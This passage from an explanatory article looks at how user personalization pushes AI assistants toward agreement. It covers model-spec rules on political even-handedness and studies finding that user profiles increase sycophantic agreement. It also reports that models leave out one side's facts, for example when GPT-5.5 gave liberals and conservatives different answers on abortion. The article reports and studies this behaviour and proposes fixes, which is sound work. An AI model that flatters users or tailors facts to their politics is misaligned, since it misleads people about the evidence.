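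The rules did not specify how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. Timoneda found no guidance on this in the version in force during the audit, or in Anthropic's published account of how it tests political even-handedness. Under OpenAI's document, models were not supposed to have an agenda, yet GPT-5.5 gave liberals and conservatives different answers on abortion. A model can follow such a rule by not promoting its own views in any conversation and still treat users differently.

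OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness the foundation. Within limits OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. On moral questions, this could favour either agreement or challenge. Two users may type the same question, one wanting support because they value winning arguments and the other wanting the best objection because they value being fair. Honesty and respect for human agency are reasons for a model to mention the other side in either case, but how often it does so will depend on training.

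### What current designs favour

On balance, personalization leads current assistants towards agreement. The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, and political information made models leave out one side's facts more often. There is less evidence that shared values make disagreement more persuasive, and an assistant can use shared values this way only if it disagrees with the user.

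The tendency is weak enough in some models that developers could probably remove most of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile, or summarizing it differently, when a question calls for correction. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which memories shaped a reply. Developers could also ask a model the same moral question on behalf of two users with opposite views and compare the answers. It would be fine for the answers to differ in tone, examples and the values they start from, but personalization has gone too far if each user hears only the facts that favour her side.

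Nearly all of this research measured what models wrote, and the effect on people could be small. Even Rathje's agreeing AI made attitudes only slightly more extreme. A profile that makes an ordinary assistant somewhat more agreeable should usually have a smaller effect than that in a single conversation.
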